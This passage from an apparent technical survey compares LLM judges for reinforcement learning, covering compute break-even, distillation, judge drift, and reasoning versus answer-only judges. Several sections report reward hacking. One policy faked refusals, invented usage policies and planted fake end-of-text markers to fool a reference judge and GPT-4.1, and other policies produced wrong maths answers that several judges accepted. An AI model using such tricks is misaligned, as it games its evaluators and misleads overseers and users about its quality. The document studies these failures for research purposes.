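In the earlier example, with a policy and judge of 8 billion parameters each, one verdict takes 56 trillion FLOPs and eight take 168 trillion with caching. If training makes one verdict as accurate as eight from the untrained judge, it saves 112 trillion FLOPs per rollout. During training, each practice verdict takes 56 trillion FLOPs to produce and 168 trillion to learn from, since the update processes the judge's input as well as its output. The savings from two rollouts therefore offset the 224 trillion FLOPs used for one practice verdict.

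If the judge trains on 20,000 examples with eight verdicts each, it produces 160,000 practice verdicts and needs 320,000 rollouts to save as much compute as its training took. A run of 1,200 steps with 512 rollouts per step has 614,400 rollouts, so the judge reaches that point about halfway through. But if one verdict from the trained judge is only as good as two from the untrained one, the judge saves 16 trillion FLOPs per rollout and needs 2.24 million rollouts, or almost four runs, to recover its training compute.

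A large judge can take so much compute that it limits the training data. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a policy to verify claims by breaking them into questions, and they called a 32-billion-parameter judge several times per question. Because of those calls, they cut the training pool from about 17,000 claims to about 5,000, and a run still took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

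Training a small judge to replace a large one can therefore save more. In the example above, one verdict from a 32-billion-parameter judge would take 224 trillion FLOPs, four times as much as one from the 8-billion-parameter judge. Suppose the smaller judge learns to match the larger one by copying 60,000 of its verdicts. Each verdict takes 224 trillion FLOPs to produce and 168 trillion to learn from. Using the smaller judge then saves 168 trillion FLOPs per rollout, so it breaks even after 140,000 rollouts, less than a quarter of the way through the 1,200-step run.

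The same reasoning applies to judges that developers pay for by the call. GPT-5 cost about $15 per 7,000 verdicts in *How2Everything*. At that rate, the 73,000 training labels would cost about $156. The 358,000 scoring calls in the *RubricEM* run would cost about $770, and each further run would cost the same amount.

It costs more to judge agents that operate a computer. In *OSReward* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of the hard cases correctly and cost about $100 for one pass over the full test set. The best judge costing under $3 was correct on 57.0% of the hard cases. Since a training run can need millions of verdicts, *OSReward* trained its own open reward model.

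A developer can also spend the one-time compute on writing programs that judge answers. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes 80 such programs, which labelled 20,000 pairs of answers for training a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Writing the programs cost about a fiftieth as much as having GPT-4 label the pairs. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's.

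### Distilling panels and tool use into one model

A panel of judges can also serve as the teacher. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 judges and reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some members were much more accurate than others, so the researchers wanted to weight the votes without using many labelled answers. The method, Weaver, estimates each member's accuracy from how often pairs of members agree and from the share of correct answers in a small labelled sample.

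With 100 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted panel selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time across four tests, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 69.1% for a plain average of ten leading reward models. The estimate assumes that members' errors are independent, given whether the answer is correct. The shared errors described earlier violate this assumption, and a model trained on the panel's scores will tend to reproduce those errors.

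Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict the panel's combined score. On GPQA, it kept 98.2% of the panel's performance. Total compute per question fell from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (10^18 operations), a 97% reduction. Most of the remaining compute seems to go to generating the answers, because the small judge adds only 0.57% to the compute used for generation. Compute for checking alone fell by 99.97%. The test setting favours the small judge, which was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, with all answers from the same generator.

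Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, distilled two tool-using checkers into one model. The first checker works forward through a mathematical solution and checks that each step follows from the last. The second starts from the final answer and checks that it satisfies the conditions of the problem. Both plan their checks, run Python code where they need a calculation, and give a verdict. The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 15,000 recorded checks that had reached the right verdict. They excluded the code's output from the training objective so that the model would not learn to imitate results it should compute. They then trained the model in both roles with reinforcement learning on 50,000 more examples.

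The trained judge picked a correct answer from 128 candidates on 79.0% of MATH problems. A reasoning model of the same size and family scored 72.4%, and a 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model scored 55.4%. On grade-school problems, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored 95.4%, above the trained judge's 93.3%. All the judges chose from the same number of answers but used different amounts of compute.

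### Practice at checking can improve answering

The compute used to train a judge can be reused if the policy starts from the judge's weights. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this on competitive programming with a 36-billion-parameter model. They labelled about 160,000 solutions from earlier training runs by running them against tests, then trained the model to predict whether a solution was correct.

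At first, the model recognized about 96% of the correct solutions but accepted too many wrong ones. During training, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. The verdicts grew to roughly 10,000 tokens each because the model traced the program's execution and constructed counterexamples.

The team then trained the model to write solutions. On 456 hard problems, accuracy levelled off at about 0.33 without the checking stage and reached about 0.38 with it, a difference of about 23 problems. Answers were around 70,000 tokens long in both runs. The run with the checking stage used more training compute, but the other run had stopped improving, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap. The researchers suggest that the model became better at judging its own solutions while writing them, but they did not test this directly.

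In earlier experiments with generative verifiers, Zhang and colleagues also found that a model learning to write solutions wrote better ones when written checks were added to its training data. The improvement was larger on puzzles where a program had written the checks than on grade-school mathematics, where a model had written them and some contained errors. Teaching the judge to write correct solutions also made it better at checking, although too many solutions in the training mix made it worse at checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, by contrast, found that training on answers alone did not improve checking.

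### When the answers change

A trained judge stays the same while the policy's answers change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how this affects the judge's accuracy, using two groups of models. On a set of olympiad-style problems, the weaker models were right in 17 to 26% of attempts and the stronger ones in 42 to 50%. Judges trained on pairs of answers from the weaker group were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, with every base model and training method tested.

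Some of that drop may be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A second comparison avoids this problem by taking one judge trained on weak answers and another trained on strong ones, and testing both on the same strong answers. Training on strong answers always helped, by as much as 7.6 points for a 24-billion-parameter judge. Updating the judge trained on weak answers with strong ones worked nearly as well for two of the three base models. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so a developer could benefit from training the judge on the prompts the policy will practise on.

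*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a policy's answers can shift in a similar way within one run, but the judge does not always become less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) had a judge score 25,600 rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in each run and measured the judge's errors against an answer key. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed flat, and its average score never rose above the policy's real accuracy. However, the policy was small and each run was short, with less than a twentieth as many rollouts as in the break-even example.

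A judge that soon goes out of date may never recover the compute used to train it. In that example, a judge that was useful for only 200,000 rollouts would not recover the compute for 160,000 practice verdicts. Updating the judge with 40,000 practice verdicts on the policy's latest answers would use less compute, which it would recover after 80,000 rollouts. The new answers also need reliable labels. For code, a program can supply them by running tests, but to label proofs, Shao and colleagues needed many extra passes over each one.

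## Whether a reasoning judge trains a better policy

Most of the evidence that reasoning improves judges comes from tests on fixed sets of answers, whereas in training the answers keep changing. Two experiments from 2026 compared policies trained with reasoning judges to policies trained with answer-only judges, and their results seem to conflict. In one, only reasoning judges produced policies that a stronger model still rated highly at the end of training. In the other, answer-only judges usually produced the policy with the higher rating.

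### Judges that learned from a stronger model

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their reference evaluator. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores for answers to general instructions. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, also learned to reproduce its chains of thought. They then used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies.

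Every policy trained with an answer-only judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried.

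With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to prevent a decline, though policies trained with it declined less severely than those trained with an answer-only judge of the same size.

Liu and colleagues also varied how long the judge reasoned. They had the reference write chains of thought at low, medium and high effort, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on each set. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

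| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the reference | Effect on the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | High scores from the judge came sooner, and reward hacking was more severe |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Stronger policies, especially the one based on Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Strongest policies on average, with the reference's scores still rising |

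A judge's agreement with the reference on fixed answers poorly predicted how its policies would turn out in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference less than the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge (85.9 compared with 87.8), but only the smaller judge's policies kept being scored higher by the reference as training went on. Giving the larger judge a rubric that the reference had written for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's, but its policies still ended in reward hacking.

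### How the winning policies got their scores

The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to fool the reference. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused on the grounds that the platform's rules did not allow it to write text. It then printed a line marking the end of its response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and made up a usage policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The reference treated the made-up usage policy as real and gave the answer a 9.

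Liu and colleagues read 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. The judging prompt already included an instruction to score such manipulative answers very low. The team rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was used to run Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares each answer with one from a baseline system. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. This policy inserted fake end-of-text markers, praised its own answers, and added requirements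 to the user's request that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own and mark the other answer down for missing them.

A high score from the reference was therefore no evidence of quality. Both kinds of judge ended up giving their policies nearly the highest possible scores, but only the answers that exploited the reasoning judges also exploited the reference. This is possibly because a judge that copies the reference's reasoning also copies its weaknesses. The slow gains before step 700 may have been real improvements, but confirming that would require a grader on which the trick does not work.

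Answers that mislead one judge can also mislead others that were not trained to resemble it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on grade-school mathematics using their own judgements, with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled Llama and Gemma models, and a strict panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them.

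A reasoning judge can miss problems even when nobody is trying to fool it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a policy for Indian languages trained with a judge that reasons about two responses before scoring them. On tasks requiring English output, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% because the policy often copied the Indian-language source text. The judge also never saw the policy's reasoning. When the developers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length of the policy's reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved.

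### With an answer key as the reference

Checking against an answer key avoids relying on a reference that the policy can fool. Wang (2026) used one in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* to check policies trained by answer-only judges on grade-school mathematics. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters evaluated each solution without the answer key. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the solution was correct.

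In 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judges accepted more of the answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates. The table shows the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the problems before this training, with three judges from one family.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
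|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

As in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a larger answer-only judge did less damage but brought no clear improvement. Some of the wrong answers it accepted looked ordinary. One solution was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), which suggests that the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter judge is weak evidence about that judge. Wang did not test reasoning judges, which might well have caught a wrong sum by checking it in writing.

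### Creative writing, where answer-only judges did better

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the two kinds of judge on short stories. Their reference was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave its verdict without reasoning. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

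The reference judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to output its verdict directly. Reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded only for the right verdict.

The policies learned through online *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the pair was dropped. Otherwise, the update made the preferred story more probable relative to the other. Every ten steps, the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the reference's comparisons of these stories determined the policy's Elo rating. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

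The reasoning judges matched the reference's verdicts on pairs of human-written stories more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But the answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight pairings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
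| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the match results, and each configuration ran once, so repeating the training could give different leads.

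The policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In a separate set of ratings, for a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the reference fell from 803 to 501. Using Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge without further training produced a policy with a lower peak, 542, but the two policies were close by the end and swapped places between steps 450 and 460.

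More training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy on fixed data rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and used each version to train a policy. The version saved at step 250 produced a better policy than the final one, although its accuracy was only 79.2%.

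The higher-rated policies did not necessarily write varied stories. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. The reference compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalize repetition across prompts.

### Larger judges and larger policies

Raychev and colleagues also varied the size of the judge while keeping the policy at 4 billion parameters. They compared runs by the average of each run's five best ratings, which depends less on one lucky result than the single best rating does. With answer-only judges, this average rose from 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,513 for one of 8 billion and 1,630 for one of 14 billion, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge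 led to a higher average (1,488) than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,437).

They then fixed the judge at 4 billion parameters and varied the policy. With the answer-only judge, larger policies did better, up to an average of 1,645 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. With the reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner and then declined. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run.

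Raychev and colleagues fitted these results with a formula in which a policy's rating rises by a fixed amount each time the policy or the judge doubles in size.

| Kind of judge | Elo per doubling of the policy | Elo per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 results, so it describes these runs better than it predicts others. Raychev and colleagues caution that it is not a rule for allocating compute.

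If the policy and the judge start at the same size, doubling the policy also adds more compute than doubling the judge. By the earlier FLOP formula, generating and learning from two stories of T tokens takes 16NT FLOPs. An answer-only judge that reads both stories in both orders takes 8MT, leaving out the prompts. Doubling the judge therefore adds a third to the total, while doubling the policy adds two thirds.

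On the fitted averages, doubling the judge gives more Elo for each added FLOP, but in the individual runs, doubling the policy does. Starting from 4 billion parameters each, doubling the answer-only judge added 46 points to the average of the best five ratings, and doubling the policy added 178. The policy's gain was nearly four times as large for twice the added compute. With one run per configuration, this is too little evidence to prefer either. Unlike a larger judge, a larger policy also needs more compute after training.

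Tests on fixed data can lead to different conclusions about how judges benefit from size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models were more accurate than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little even at 70 billion, while generative judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Raychev and colleagues did not test scalar models, but their results show that such accuracy gains may not carry over to training.

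### A different judge finds no clear winner

Raychev and colleagues used a second model, Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the best-rated versions of four 4-billion-parameter policies. One pair of policies had trained with 4-billion-parameter judges and the other with 14-billion-parameter judges. In each pair, one policy had trained with a reasoning judge and the other with a non-reasoning judge. Qwen3-235B compared the two policies' stories for 40 prompts per pair and was not told which judge had trained which policy.

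It preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The count was 17 of 40 for the smaller judges and 25 of 40 for the larger ones. Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

These comparisons still suggest a smaller advantage than the original ratings did. The original leads of 135 and 269 points imply that the answer-only judges' policies should have won about 68% and 82% of the comparisons, or roughly 75% overall, which is well above the interval. The second model may have judged by different criteria, because its instructions named qualities such as originality and coherence, which the original prompt did not. But much of the lead seems to depend on the grader. Human raters did not compare the stories, so nobody knows which policy wrote better ones.

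### What could reconcile the two experiments

A test by Liu and colleagues suggests part of an explanation. They trained reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, without the reference's chains of thought. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0 for agreement with the reference, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the chains. But policies trained with either new judge ended up reward hacking, much like those trained with answer-only judges.

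Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges by rewarding correct verdicts. Their reference produced no reasoning for the judges to copy. The closest alternative they tried was training a 4-billion-parameter judge on reasoning from Qwen3-32B, which gave an accuracy of only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. Both experiments may therefore be evidence that a reasoning judge trained only on verdicts offers little protection from reward hacking.

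This would explain why the reasoning judges had no advantage on stories, but not why they did worse than answer-only judges. The choice of reference judges may explain that. In each experiment, the most successful judges reached verdicts the same way as the reference, which reasoned first in one case and answered at once in the other. Judges that work the same way may make similar mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and a policy that exploits one judge's mistakes would then also score well with the other.

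Raychev and colleagues suggest that as the policy's stories become less like the training data, the judges may increasingly revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. The reference is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it might share more of these preferences with the answer-only judges than with the reasoning ones.

All of this is a hypothesis. The experiments also differed in subject matter, training algorithm and length of training, any of which could matter. Comparing answers in pairs is a less likely cause, because reasoning judges also did better than answer-only ones when Liu and colleagues used pairwise comparison. A direct test would train both kinds of judge on the same labels, then grade the resulting policies with an answer-only reference, a reasoning reference and human readers.

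### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge trained only on verdicts gets the full reward for a correct verdict even if its reasons are bad. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge may correctly choose the first, but for its bullet points rather than its sympathy. Rewarding this verdict makes the judge more likely to favour bullet points again, and a policy trained by that judge can raise its score by adding them.

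Lai and colleagues measured how often judges reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons by having Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone, its accuracy on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their method, R-Align, gives a reward only if the verdict is correct and a second model confirms that the reasons match the reference explanation. R-Align reduced the share to 29.2%.

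They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The last column of the table averages scores on the four mathematics, science and programming tests, whose answers a program can check.

| Judge used in training | Average of all eight tests | Average of the four checkable tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 64.2 |
| 8B, no further training | 58.1 | 62.8 |
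| 8B, trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| 14B, no further training | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 61.7 | 63.4 |

At both sizes, training the judge with its reasons checked led to a better policy than training it on verdicts alone. This supports the idea that what a judge learns about the reference's reasoning matters in policy training. But every policy got worse on the four tests with checkable answers, and the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge did no better on them than the one trained with a judge that had no further training. The overall gains came mainly from benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, where a language model grades the answers and might score them higher than they deserve.

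Lai and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy only weakly predicted how good a policy it would train, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on three datasets. The share of cases where the judge had both the right verdict and the right reasons was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures rest on only about seven judges. The 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* was about as accurate on HelpSteer3 as an ordinary Qwen3-14B, at 74.7% compared with 74.1%, but it gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Both judges gave steadily higher scores during training, but the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge got much worse on the tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

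*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that judges' reasons move further from human reasons when training rewards only the verdict. Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict raised a measure of how well they matched human reasons from 25% to 37%. None of these experiments trained answer-only judges for comparison, so they show how to improve a reasoning judge but not whether reasoning is worth the compute.

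### Turning verdicts into rewards

The benefit of reasoning may also depend on how the judge's verdict is converted into a reward. *RRC* compared generative judges with and without reasoning when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to the rollout being better than a comparison answer, which the current policy generated by always choosing its most likely next token. This reward suits reasoning judges poorly because their probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1.

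With this reward, the judge's reasoning made little difference. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the policy scored 31.4% when trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge that reasoned and 32.4% with one that did not. With 8-billion-parameter judges, it scored 35.8% with reasoning and 35.1% without.

The scores rose to 35.8% and 39.4% when the reasoning judge compared each rollout with several answers from an earlier model and the number of wins became the reward. Taking eight votes on each comparison raised them to 37.5% and 41.3%. The developers did not test this method with answer-only judges, which might have gained as much from the extra comparisons. The conversion cannot explain the creative writing results either, because DPO uses only which story won.

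### A small reasoning judge or a large answer-only one

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues gave the two kinds of judge equal compute. The answer-only judges usually did better on creative writing, even though they used less compute than reasoning judges of the same size. Equal compute would have allowed a larger answer-only judge or more rollouts.

A reasoning judge can use less compute than an answer-only judge if it is much smaller. By the formula 2M × (R + W), a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads R tokens and writes 982 uses 8 × (R + 982) billion FLOPs. A 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge uses 28 × R billion, leaving out the few tokens of its verdict. The two are equal when R is about 393 tokens, and the smaller judge uses fewer FLOPs on longer text. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the break-even length is about 1,310 tokens.

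| Tokens the judge reads | 4B reasoning judge | 8B reasoning judge | 14B answer-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11 trillion FLOPs | 22 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 1,000 | 16 trillion | 32 trillion | 28 trillion |
| 2,500 | 28 trillion | 56 trillion | 70 trillion |

The prompt, answer and grading instructions will usually total more than 400 tokens. The 982-token figure comes from the 8-billion-parameter judge, so the comparison assumes that the smaller reasoning judge reasons for about as long. If it does, the smaller judge, whose policies' scores from the reference kept rising, used less than half as many FLOPs on a typical text as the largest answer-only judge. But at least one of those policies got its score by fooling the reference, so the lower compute use is not evidence that the smaller judge trained a better policy.

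The smaller judge can still take longer. On an H800, the 14-billion-parameter judge can read 2,500 tokens in about 0.07 seconds, while a 4-billion-parameter judge needs about 2.3 seconds to generate a single 982-token verdict. Each rollout waits at least that long for its verdict, even if the chip generates many verdicts at once.

The reasoning judges also took more compute to train. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned answer-only judges for one or two passes over the data, at about 80 GPU-hours per pass. The reasoning judges needed two or three passes, followed by 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mainly reduced the share of badly formatted verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%, so a developer who could fix the formatting another way might avoid most of the extra compute.

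## Whether a cheaper judge falls behind an improving policy

A fixed judge has fallen behind if its scores exceed the reference evaluator's scores on the same answers by more than they did before. The evidence that longer training can widen this gap is much stronger than the evidence that larger policies do.

The policy can still be improving when the gap between the judge's and the reference's scores widens. If the judge's average score rises from 50 to 80 while the reference's rises from 50 to 60, the policy has improved only a third as much as its training score suggests.

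### How training finds a judge's errors

Suppose that at the start of training, 40% of a policy's answers are correct, 59% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% contain a kind of mistake that the judge never notices, such as an invented citation. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of those with ordinary mistakes, and all of those with the unnoticed mistake. Its verdict is right on 92% of the answers, which would look good on a fixed test.

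Training makes each kind of answer more or less common depending on its average reward. A simple model of this multiplies each kind's share by e^(t × reward), where t is the amount of training, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Amount of training (t) | Correct answers | Answers with the unnoticed mistake | Judge's average score | Judge's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
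| 0 | 40% | 1% | 40% | 92% |
| 5 | 94% | 4% | 89% | 87% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% | 92% | 76% |
| 40 | 42% | 58% | 96% | 38% |
| 60 | 9% | 91% | 99% | 8% |

At first, the policy raises its score mainly by replacing ordinary mistakes with correct answers, so its answers improve. Once the ordinary mistakes are gone, it can raise its score only by replacing correct answers, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, with wrong answers that the judge always accepts. The judge stays the same, but its accuracy falls sharply because the answers have changed.

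Suppose a second judge rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, whatever the mistake. Its verdicts are right only 85% of the time at the start, yet it trains a better policy than the more accurate judge does, and by t = 20 practically all of that policy's answers are correct. Wrong rejections slow training because correct answers get less reward than they should, but such rejections don't reward any particular kind of wrong answer.

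False acceptances are probably most harmful on problems the policy cannot solve, because the wrong answer that the judge accepts is compared only with other wrong answers. If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group are wrong and the judge accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38.

All this assumes the judge keeps accepting the same kind of mistake. If it accepts wrong answers at random, no kind of mistake earns more reward than another, and the errors only shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances.

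### Flawed verifiers compared with an exact one

Arunkumar and colleagues tested systematic errors in a setting where a program can compute the true score of every answer. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an action, citing some of ten features such as the user's role or the tool requested. The program identified the features that determined the decision. An explanation's true score was high if it cited those features and left out the others.

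The policy was trained for 150 steps against the exact score, and then separately against several flawed verifiers. Its true score before this training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Ignores unnecessary features, if those cited are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Checks only that the explanation cites the necessary features | 0.692 |
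| Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The policy learned to cite more features when trained with the verifier that ignored unnecessary ones. The average number cited per explanation, out of ten, rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In the first run, the verifier gave a score of 0.940 on test cases, while the true score was 0.667.

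Frequent random misreading also did serious damage. To compare different kinds of error fairly, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and adjusted for training steps in which all rollouts scored the same. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations reduced the policy's true score 2.3 times as much as those that underrated them (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A replication with different software gave a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

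The verifier that ignored unnecessary features lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten replications. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of weights trained did not explain the gap.

The language model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. It usually ranked explanations correctly and, on the training tasks, tended to underrate them slightly. This was a single short run with a small policy, but it shows that an imperfect judge doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

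### A weak and a strong judge in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two judges on open-ended questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues also used as their reference evaluator. The settings were otherwise identical.

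The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had switched from unmet to met since the previous check. They counted a switch as incorrect if all three panel members judged the criterion unmet. The table also gives each judge's accuracy on answers from the untrained policy, measured against the panel's majority vote.

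| Subject and judge | Verdicts matching the panel | Verdicts that were false acceptances | New credits that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

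With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close. Whether a fixed judge falls behind during training therefore depends on the judge.

The 65% figure covers only new credits, so it does not mean that most of the policy's reward was false. The incorrect share can also rise because real progress slows, even if the policy gains no more false credits per period than before. For example, if a policy gains 61 real credits and 39 false ones in one period, then 21 real and 39 false ones in a later period, the incorrect share rises from 39% to 65%.

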